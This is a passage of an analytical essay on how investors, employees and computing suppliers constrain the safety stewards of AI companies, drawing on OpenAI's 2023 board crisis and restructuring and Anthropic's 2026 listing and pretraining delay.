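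The extension can account for a rival by adding r, the social value of the rival's product, which reaches the market only if the steward's company closes. As long as V is greater than r, the steward should now refuse if q is greater than (V − r)/(V − r + g). The threshold depends on how much better the steward's product is than the rival's.

If the two products are equally good, society loses nothing when the company closes, so the steward should refuse even if it is unlikely to succeed. If the rival's product is much worse, refusing becomes dangerous. With V = 5, g = 10 and r = −20, the threshold for refusing rises from 1/3 to 5/7, or about 71%. A steward that thinks its company is far more responsible than its rivals is therefore easier to pressure, and may even release a harmful product to keep out a worse one.

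The economists Hart and Zingales consider a similar problem in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). A company that chooses a clean but costly technology may lose its whole market to a dirtier rival. If it chooses the dirty technology, it makes money and may do less damage than the rival would have. They ask whether doing harm is acceptable when someone else would do it anyway, and leave the question open.

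Hart and Zingales also show that competition can sometimes make responsible choices cheaper. Suppose a product costs $6 to make with a dirty method and $8 with a clean one. At a price of $10, choosing the clean method costs shareholders $2 of profit per unit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the dirty method earns only $1 per unit and the clean one would lose money. Shareholders who insisted on clean production would have to close the company, but they would give up only $1 per unit. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers may care much more about the company's survival than this calculation allows, and that shareholders might then vote for the dirty method to keep it open.

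### A steward that never compromises

If giving way invites threats, a steward might do better by making clear that it will never give way. The investor in the earlier example would lose $100 million by closing the company to avoid a $10 million cost. If that investor is sure the steward will refuse, it has no reason to threaten to close the company. The product then comes out with the feature, and society gets 15 rather than 5.

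Weiss doubts that society would want a steward completely immune to pressure. He argues that the people in control would have to be "fundamentalists" who minimise risk at all costs, and that they would block beneficial products too. Nearly every useful product carries some risk. A medicine that saves thousands of people may seriously harm a few, and a steward that accepted no risk would keep it from everyone.

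His reply is convincing against a steward that refuses all risk, but a steward could refuse to give in to any threat and still accept some risk. It could weigh benefits and harms in the ordinary way and ignore what anyone threatens to do. When nobody was threatening it, this steward would approve the same products as Weiss's ideal one.

Weiss's objection still has some force against this narrower policy. If the investor really will leave, a steward that ignores threats lets the company close, and society loses a product worth 5. For products like this one, with a feature worth 10, the policy is worthwhile if the company survives more than a third of refusals. A lower survival rate is enough if the steward's reputation deters some investors from making threats.

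The steward also has to convince people that it will keep its word. OpenAI's directors called their decision the only way to defend the mission, and people who doubted them turned out to be right. A legal duty might make a refusal more believable. Fried and Reiter note that on safety and security issues, OpenAI's current charter requires directors of the business to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director can therefore tell an investor that she is not allowed to consider lost profit when deciding those issues.

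OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that OpenAI's survival is essential to that mission could give way and still follow the charter. The charter rules out giving way out of greed, but the steward in Weiss's model does so out of concern for society.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales, writing about takeovers of public companies, use "amoral drift" for a company's gradual loss of concern for the harm it does. Suppose a company could make $150 by a dirty method that causes $60 of pollution damage, but chooses a clean method and makes $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders a price that values the company at $120, and says that anyone who holds out will later get a price that values it at $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so even those who dislike pollution sell.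 The bidder switches to the dirty method and makes a $30 profit. Directors who see this coming may choose the dirty method themselves to keep their jobs.

Nobody has a similar reason to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer would have to pay at least $150 for a business that would then make only $100. Hart and Zingales think changes in American law have made such takeovers much harder. They think some drift may continue, though, because many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

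The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies soon after OpenAI reinstated Altman. According to Board Agenda (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, and that even a creative governance structure would struggle to contain the profit motive.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, develops the idea further. It attributes the drift to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own shares and also provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell or complain, but a research team or a computing supplier can also halt the company's work, and its shares give it a financial reason to do so.

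The chapter gives the same explanation as Weiss for why formal control can fail. It argues that OpenAI's board, once it faced its employees and Microsoft, had little choice but to give in or risk destroying the enterprise. In both accounts, the directors could still have cared about safety.

In Weiss's example, the danger comes from an investor who provides only money, whereas the chapter treats traditional shareholders as almost no threat to these companies and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. The chapter also describes a change over years, while Weiss describes one decision. The ten small concessions suggest how single decisions could add up to such a change, since a steward with unchanged values can give up a little at a time until not much is left.

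The chapter speculates that OpenAI's board may also have misjudged its position because it was so far removed from the staff's daily work and from the business's dependence on Microsoft. If so, the directors refused because they badly overestimated q, and a steward that knew the company better might have avoided the confrontation or prepared for it.

Most of the chapter's remedies are meant to give powerful people less reason to make threats by changing what they want. For example, a company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals, so that a safety feature would cost them less. It could also raise money through bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its social purpose, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise demand shares. According to the chapter, enough investors probably wouldn't buy such bonds. The chapter also notes that employees usually receive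 performance shares after three years, while some dangers from their work may take much longer to appear.

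## How much does reliance on investors' money weaken stewards?

Reliance on investors weakens a steward most when the company will soon run out of cash and few other investors could replace the money. OpenAI needed so much capital in 2024 and 2025 that investors could make their funding conditional on a new corporate structure, although OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors. By late 2026, Anthropic had about $200 billion in the bank and could refuse any single investor, but it may need to raise more before 2030.

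### Paying in stages

Venture capital funds rarely give a startup all the money it will need upfront. They pay for a year or two of work, then decide whether to pay for more based on how it went. This practice, called staged financing, limits a fund's losses on a bad company. It also keeps the company coming back for money, and Weiss points out that the fund's leverage grows as the company's cash runs down.

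Suppose a startup has $24 million and spends $2 million a month more than it earns, so its cash will last a year. If it takes six months to close a deal with a new investor, the startup can turn down its existing one during the first six months. After that, it would run out of money before a new deal closed.

The timing also affects what a steward can do. If the steward orders a three-month safety test at the end of month two, the company finishes it with seven months of cash left. If the steward gives the same order at the end of month ten, the company can finish the test only if the existing investor agrees to pay for it.

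William Sahlman, in a 1990 paper that Weiss quotes, called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". Paul Gompers's *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995) examined staging in a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Funds left less time between rounds in industries that spent heavily on research or had few physical assets. They stopped funding companies when they learned that the prospects were poor. Companies that went public had received more money, over more rounds, than companies that went bankrupt or were acquired.

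In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied the contracts for 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. Many contracts gave investors full control if the company did badly and let founders keep or regain more control if it did well, though the investors still kept their share of the money.

These studies concern founders and investors, not stewards, and they don't measure safety. Still, they suggest that a steward's real power will vary with how well the company is doing, even if its legal rights stay the same. Investors have the most say over a research company with a disappointing product and three months of cash left, which is also the kind of company most tempted to release something too early.

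### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI used staged financing on a very large scale. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years.

The next deal showed more clearly how much money OpenAI could lose by keeping its old structure. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and the other $30 billion around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not finished restructuring by 31 December, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

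The profit caps were a large part of what investors reportedly wanted to change. If an early investor put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times that amount, and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the rest. Venture funds count on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, so a cap takes away the returns they most want.

Investors got ordinary stock in the restructuring of October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money by the end of that year. The Foundation received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to everything above the caps, which would have been worth a huge amount if OpenAI had far exceeded expectations, and little otherwise.

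The investors did not get control of the business. The Foundation kept its power over directors and its safety committee's veto. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, since their objections could have blocked the deal, so the outcome may not show that the Foundation itself resisted the investors. SoftBank may also have cared more about its share of the profits than about who appointed the directors, since it paid in full with the nonprofit still in charge.

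Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about OpenAI with Idan Reiter, doubts that anyone would have designed this arrangement from scratch. He told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that OpenAI chose to start as a nonprofit and then "was constrained in how it could evolve in response to the need for funds". Weiss similarly finds it unsurprising that investors demanded bigger changes as OpenAI needed more from them.

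The pressure could return when OpenAI tries to list on the stock market. Fried thinks that if the company has trouble getting a reasonable price, it could go back to the attorneys general for new terms. The Foundation would have its own reason to agree, because a higher price would make its stake more valuable.

The restructuring settled ownership and powers of appointment. It does not show whether OpenAI's directors ever accepted more risk in a particular product to keep investors happy. A steward can make such a concession without giving up any legal right, so it would not appear in a charter.

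### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic had raised far more than it had spent by the time it filed for its listing. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts cash and short-term investments lower, at $122 billion. Investors had put in $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

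Anthropic's business also covered its own costs for a time. Tully reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, of which Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion, but a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million operating loss. The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could easily afford such a loss, since it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

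When Anthropic went public in November, it received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private sale of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, several of which were already its suppliers. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of this after fees.

Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of that money, subject to conditions. AMD, for example, was going to buy stock in steps as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Anthropic instead sold them the shares at the listing, so it got the cash without having to meet the conditions. In *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, Phillips (2026) puts the company's expected cash and short-term investments after the listing at roughly $200 billion.

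Suppose an investor now offers Anthropic another $5 billion if it releases a model two months early. That is 2.5% of what the company already has. Anthropic can refuse and carry on, so a steward doesn't have to choose between an early release and the company's survival. In the bargaining model, the chance of surviving a refusal is close to one. An investor who understands this has little reason to make the demand.

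Anthropic's existing stockholders have even less to threaten it with. They have already paid for their shares and generally cannot ask for the money back, whereas OpenAI's investors reportedly could after the 2024 round. A stockholder who dislikes a safety decision can sell to someone else, but the sale takes no money out of the company.

### What investors can still do

A falling share price makes Anthropic's next round of fundraising more expensive. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 600 million shares at $83 each, or twice as many at half that price. A lower price doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic already has, and the public stockholders cannot vote out its board.

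Anthropic may well have to raise more money. It has about $900 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing, and Phillips reports that about half of that is due before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $290 billion over that period. The company would need another $160 billion to meet those commitments, and more to pay its staff and other bills.

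Revenue has been growing very fast, so this is a pessimistic case. Williams thinks Anthropic could easily pay if growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to its limit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

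Founders and employees who own stock also lose money when the share price falls. A 10% drop from the offer price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give most of their wealth away. The trust's directors could therefore face resistance to a costly safety measure from colleagues watching the price, even if no investor has objected.

Public stockholders are harder to bargain with than a single investor. A venture fund can say what it wants, and a steward can judge whether the fund is bluffing. Thousands of stockholders just sell their shares, often without giving a reason, so directors have to guess how they will react. Nervous directors might drop a safety measure that stockholders would have accepted.

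### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to make its behaviour match human intentions more closely. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

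The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that the delay could last longer if the model was not safe and secure enough by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models. In his announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

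Some stockholders may have been surprised. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. If investors had badly wanted the company to go as fast as possible, the stock price would probably have dropped. Its rise is some evidence that a company with plenty of cash can accept a modest delay for safety.

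The share price is weak evidence, though, because it can move for many reasons. Nolan also describes rumours over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those. Others may have liked the better security because a rival could use a stolen model to compete with Anthropic. The company also kept selling its existing models, so the delay cost it no sales that day.

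No investor is known to have demanded that Anthropic start training on time, so there is no known case of it refusing such a demand. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided" on the delay, so it is unclear whether the decision came before or after the money from its listing arrived.

The delay also reveals little about the trust, because Amodei presented it as the company's own decision and the reports do not mention the trustees. The trust would face a much harder test if its directors wanted to hold back a finished, profitable model for several months against the founders' wishes, in a year when Anthropic had to sell more stock.

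### Does a steward make it more expensive to raise money?

A company raises money from investors by giving them part of its future profits. Suppose a startup wants to raise $100 million, and investors think it is worth $400 million with ordinary governance. The new investors would get a fifth of the company, which would be worth $500 million with their money included. If a steward makes them nervous and they value the startup at only $300 million, they would get a quarter for the same $100 million. Having the steward would therefore leave the founders and earlier investors with 75% of the company instead of 80%.

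Weiss expects investors to ask for such a discount. Venture funds usually want some control over when a startup is sold, so that they can block a bad offer or get their money out of a stalled company. If a steward can stop a sale because it distrusts the buyer, investors take on a hard-to-price risk. A startup that cannot raise enough at the lower price may have to drop useful products along with dangerous ones.

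Weiss thinks famous companies can escape much of this cost, because investors will accept unusual terms for the chance to own a piece of them. Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the industry benchmark. He also expects a weak steward to cost less than a strong one, so some of Anthropic's good terms may reflect the limits on its trust, including the stockholders' power to end it.

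Anthropic's listing fits Weiss's account of famous companies. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). Buyers paid more than expected even though they could read in the prospectus that the trust would elect most of the board.

Even so, the trust may have cost the company a great deal. If investors would have paid $90 a share without it, Anthropic gave up almost $8 billion in the public offering alone. Nobody can check this, because there is no otherwise identical company without a trust to compare it with. The same documents gave the founders a majority of the general vote, so any discount could be due to that majority instead of the trust.

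SoftBank's deal with OpenAI comes closer to a comparison, because the same investor offered the same company up to $40 billion with a new structure and perhaps only $20 billion with the old one. SoftBank paid the full amount after OpenAI changed the investors' economic rights but left the nonprofit in control. The caps on returns therefore probably deterred SoftBank more than the steward did, and the deal supports Weiss less than the $20 billion difference suggests. SoftBank might also have paid to protect the money it had already invested, whatever it thought of the nonprofit.

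Gioino reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded their own companies without a steward after leaving OpenAI. Both were well known enough to attract investors on unusual terms, so the cost of capital may not be why they went without one. They may have wanted to keep control themselves, or concluded from OpenAI's experience that stewards don't work. Their choices therefore don't show what a steward would cost an ordinary startup.

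A company's bargaining power with investors can also fade. OpenAI's nonprofit had control from the beginning but still had to renegotiate the company's structure when the company needed tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February 2026, before the $65 billion round and the listing, so investors in both knew about that right when they bought shares. Anthropic may lose that advantage if it has to go back to investors with little cash left. A company that wants its steward to last should try to raise money well before it needs it, while investors are competing to buy in.

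## What happens when founders and staff can leave?

Founders and staff who can leave together can force a steward to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make. OpenAI's employees did this in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. They stood to gain financially from his return, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board had barely explained itself. Each of these probably contributed, but it is impossible to tell from one episode how much.

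### What a company cannot own

An AI company's charter determines who controls the code, data and model weights that the company owns. The company does not own what its researchers remember, such as which experiments failed or why a training run went wrong. Some of this is written down, but a new team might need many months to work out the rest.

Contracts can make it expensive for founders and staff to leave, but cannot stop them. Employees usually earn their stock over several years and lose the unearned part if they quit, but a rival can compensate them for that loss. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

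One researcher seldom has much power over an employer. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and can find and train three replacements a month. If one quits, the company recovers in about ten days. If 60 quit on the same day, recovery takes 20 months, and rivals may have overtaken the company by then. A steward could refuse the demands of those 60 people if they threatened to quit one at a time over several years, but might have to give in if they acted together.

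A famous leader gives staff a reason to act together. Weiss cites *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), by the legal scholars Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel, on founders' influence. They argue that a chief executive can dominate a company without owning much of it if directors and investors believe that nobody else could do the job as well. The belief gives the chief executive power even when it is mistaken. A board that dismisses such a person has to deal with frightened investors and customers, however able the successor is.

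Altman's power was mostly of this kind. He ran OpenAI and raised its money, while other people did the research. Their knowledge strengthened his position because so many of them were willing to follow him.

### Five days in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members at the time: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and investors and employees had no vote.

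Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case made public many messages and hours of sworn testimony before a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When the three outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

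GeekWire used more than 200 court documents to reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon the next day they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The board's public statement said little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By that night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of others had resigned.

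On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues. They had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday.

The directors were looking for replacements too. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board that weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had suggested it. He was very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have given the board experienced managers and researchers to replace those who left.

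Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that the board was definitely not facing such circumstances.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. The same night, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman would join Microsoft (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. Sutskever also signed the letter.

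By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over a new board. Altman sent names to Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to one. Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, but it was helping to choose the people who would oversee the nonprofit's mission.

That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who stayed on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

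The old directors did win two concessions from Altman, who came back without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought these terms "too risky", because Summers might then decide Altman's future. Altman replied that he disliked them but wanted to save the company.

### Why the board lost

The resignations began before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. OpenAI's researchers could expect offers from several companies, so they would probably have had a good deal of power over the board even without Microsoft.

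Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave much safer to carry out. Without it, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and the team might have scattered across many companies. Microsoft could keep them together, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of their work. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, including matching the stock they would lose.

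In his 2026 testimony, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he described the hiring plans as a precaution. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Even if all of this is true, it would not have helped the board, because Microsoft did not have to demand anything once staff knew they could move there together.

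Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the previous one. SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees each held more than $10 million in shares. The day after the dismissal, The Information's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. CNBC (2023) reported at the end of the month that his return had cleared the way for the sale.

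The number of signatures on the letter is weak evidence of employees' motives. Those who cared only about money had good reason to sign, but so did those who admired Altman or feared that years of work would be lost.

Sutskever's behaviour is more informative because he owned equity and voted for a dismissal that put its value at risk. He testified that he was not concerned about losing it. He then changed sides to save the company, a move he called "a Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt). So at least one signatory was probably not acting mainly for money.

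The directors made things worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, and called the episode "amateur city". Murati had less than a day to prepare. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him and had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described in the memo. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which suggests that nobody had seriously planned for a revolt.

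Better explanations might not have been enough. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so she knew much of the evidence against Altman. She testified that she had concerns about how he led. She still worked for his return, and said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it. She may have agreed with some of the board's criticisms but thought dismissing Altman would do more harm than keeping him. Other employees might have reached the same conclusion if they had seen the memo.

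If OpenAI's board had explained why it fired Altman, employees might have split, and the board would have been in a stronger position facing 300 resignations than 700. Microsoft might also have been less eager to take Altman's side. The board's silence probably turned a serious loss of staff into a threat to the whole company, though there is no way to test this.

Toner's account was more critical of Murati. She testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. If so, the board might have held out if it had secured her support before it acted. A steward that plans to dismiss a popular leader needs a successor whom the staff will follow, and needs to know beforehand whether that person will stay.

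### One case, and a threat that nobody tested

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls OpenAI's workforce "irreplaceable". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the employees never left and the board never had to replace them. SemiAnalysis wrote that hundreds were already moving to Microsoft, but they never moved. Some of the 700 who signed the letter might have stayed if the board had held out, since signing is easy once most of your colleagues have signed.

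The surviving evidence is also incomplete. GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support its claims. The witnesses testified roughly two years or more after the events, and most of them had reputations to protect.

The dispute was also about a person, and employees who would resign to save a chief executive they admire might not resign because a steward delayed a product by three months. They would have no departing leader to follow, and some would agree with the delay.

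Staff can even strengthen a steward. Suppose a company's founders want to release a model that its safety researchers think is dangerous, and the steward objects. If 50 of those researchers threaten to quit unless the founders back down, the company's dependence on them helps the steward. Whether OpenAI's staff used their power for or against its steward depended on what they believed and what they stood to gain.

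The mix of employees therefore matters. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded its Superalignment Team, which had researched how to control very powerful AI. When safety researchers leave after a dispute, a steward has fewer potential allies in the next one.

### Hiring the team and leaving the company

Other large companies have since hired a startup's founders and many of its staff, and paid for a licence to its technology, without buying the startup. The startup still exists and has its charter, but the people who made it valuable work somewhere else.

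Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff in March 2024. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which built AI agents. In August, Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and some of its researchers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

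None of the three startups is known to have had a steward, so we can only guess how one would have fared. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, though, so its directors had to balance profit with the public interest. Suleyman and his colleagues owed no such duty under Inflection's charter once they worked for Microsoft.

Suppose a steward can veto any sale of a startup. A large technology company offers $600 million for a licence and jobs to 80 of the startup's 100 staff. The steward thinks the buyer is careless and wants to stop the deal. It may be able to refuse the licence, but it cannot stop the 80 people from resigning. If it refuses and they leave anyway, the buyer gets most of the knowledge, the investors get nothing, and the steward controls a company with 20 employees and an ageing model.

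If the steward agrees instead, it can ask for something in return, such as a promise that the buyer will test the model before using it. How much it can get depends on how badly the buyer needs the code and the weights. A buyer that only wants the people has little reason to make promises. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors were in an even weaker position, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

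Some investors count on such deals. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures says an investor in a famous founder's startup can assume a company like Microsoft would pay a billion or two for the team if things went badly. Investors usually have a right to be repaid before the founders receive anything, so a deal of that size could return their money. Investors who expect this have less reason to help a steward keep the staff.

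To prepare for this, a steward could have the company write safety duties into its licences from the beginning, or give part of the staff's stock only to people who stay through a dispute. Neither would stop a rival with enough money from hiring them away. The licence duties would still bind whoever used the technology, but that would help only if the technology still mattered after its makers had left.

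### Turning influence into votes

When everyone thinks a company cannot do without its founders, the founders have a reason to ask for special voting rights. These rights last as long as the charter provides, even if a few bad years end the influence that came from the founders' reputation.

Anthropic's founders obtained their voting control just before the company's listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The seven founders owned roughly equal amounts, about 14% in total. Their Class F share gives them 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that it would let each founder keep a say in that vote even after giving away 98% of their stock.

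Investors probably accepted this partly because they wanted the founders to stay. That is an inference, since the trust, the company's growth and a shortage of similar stocks may also have influenced them. The Next Web says the purpose was to keep public stockholders from deciding the company's direction.

On paper, the trust's four directors could apparently outvote the founders' three and dismiss Amodei, much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But the founders could then threaten to leave, and the trust could face the same problem OpenAI's directors did. Each founder already owns stock worth billions, so quitting would not make them poor.

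The founders could be slightly less willing to walk out because they might lose their control of the general vote. Class F lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, so five founders leaving in protest might end that control if quitting their jobs also means giving up their place in the holding company. Altman had no such votes to lose in 2023.

Murati reportedly sought a stronger right at Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded after leaving OpenAI. During negotiations over a $2 billion investment in 2025, The Information reported that she would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined. According to Garfinkle, who describes the report, the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares.

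On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each, so she would win 5–4 even if they all opposed her. A steward that chose all four of them still could not win a board vote, whereas Anthropic's trust needs only its four directors to win one. A founder with Murati's terms does not have to threaten to leave, because no board can decide against her.

Investors disagreed about the idea. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had seen such a term only once before, said it stops investors from taking over a board as they add seats with each funding round. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of having a board, and expected few investors to agree to it. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings pointed out that terms like these sometimes only write down who is already in charge.

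Stevens's point applies well to a company's first years, when a board that overruled Murati might lose her and most of her team. It weakens as the company grows. After ten years the company might have a thousand capable people and no longer need its founder, but she would still win every vote unless later investors had negotiated an end to that right. Garfinkle expects them to try if the company does badly, but they may not want to if it does well while taking dangerous risks.

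### If AI systems do the research

A company might depend less on its staff if AI systems did more of its research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that the core of its business is using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The filing is evidence of what Anthropic intends. It is conjecture that success would weaken employees in a dispute with a board, and there are good arguments on both sides.

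Suppose 100 researchers do all of a company's research. If half of them leave, the company loses half its research output. If AI systems take over 90% of the work and people do the other 10%, losing half the people might reduce output by only 5%. A board could then refuse to give in to a threatened walkout that would have ruined the company a few years earlier.

This assumes that the human work is separate from the AI systems' work. If people choose every research direction and check every important result, the AI systems may have to wait for them. Losing half of those people could again cut output by half, however much of the other work the AI systems do. Fewer people would also have to agree on a threat to leave. OpenAI's staff needed a letter with 700 names, but if only ten people knew how to direct an automated laboratory, they could reach agreement more easily.

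Automation could also mean that departing staff no longer take most of the valuable knowledge with them. If an AI system has learned which experiments failed and why, that knowledge is in weights and records that the company owns, and a rival that hired the staff would need a licence to get it. A steward would then have more bargaining power when another company tried to hire its team.

Founders who left could also start a new company more easily. If they could rent AI systems nearly as good as those at their old company, they might need 20 employees instead of 500. A famous founder could then credibly threaten to leave even if no colleagues came along.

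Employees who worry about safety would lose power in the same way as employees who want a popular leader back. If the company could carry on without its researchers, their refusal to work on a dangerous model would no longer delay the model, and the steward would have to stop it alone. Automated research also uses a lot of computing power, so a company that needed fewer people would probably depend more on whoever supplies its chips and data centres.

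## What power do suppliers of computing have?

A supplier of computing can slow or stop an AI company's work without owning any of its stock. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for years. It also had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and the deal it agreed to weakened one of the nonprofit's powers. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, so no single one can easily dictate to its directors. But Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing that it needs its revenue to keep growing.

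### Why computing is harder to replace than money

A supplier of computing is harder for an AI company to replace than an investor, because one investor's money is as useful as another's. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, in buildings with enough electricity and cooling, and few companies can rent out that much at once. A company with good prospects can usually find a new investor within months, but it may have to wait for a new supplier to finish building a data centre.

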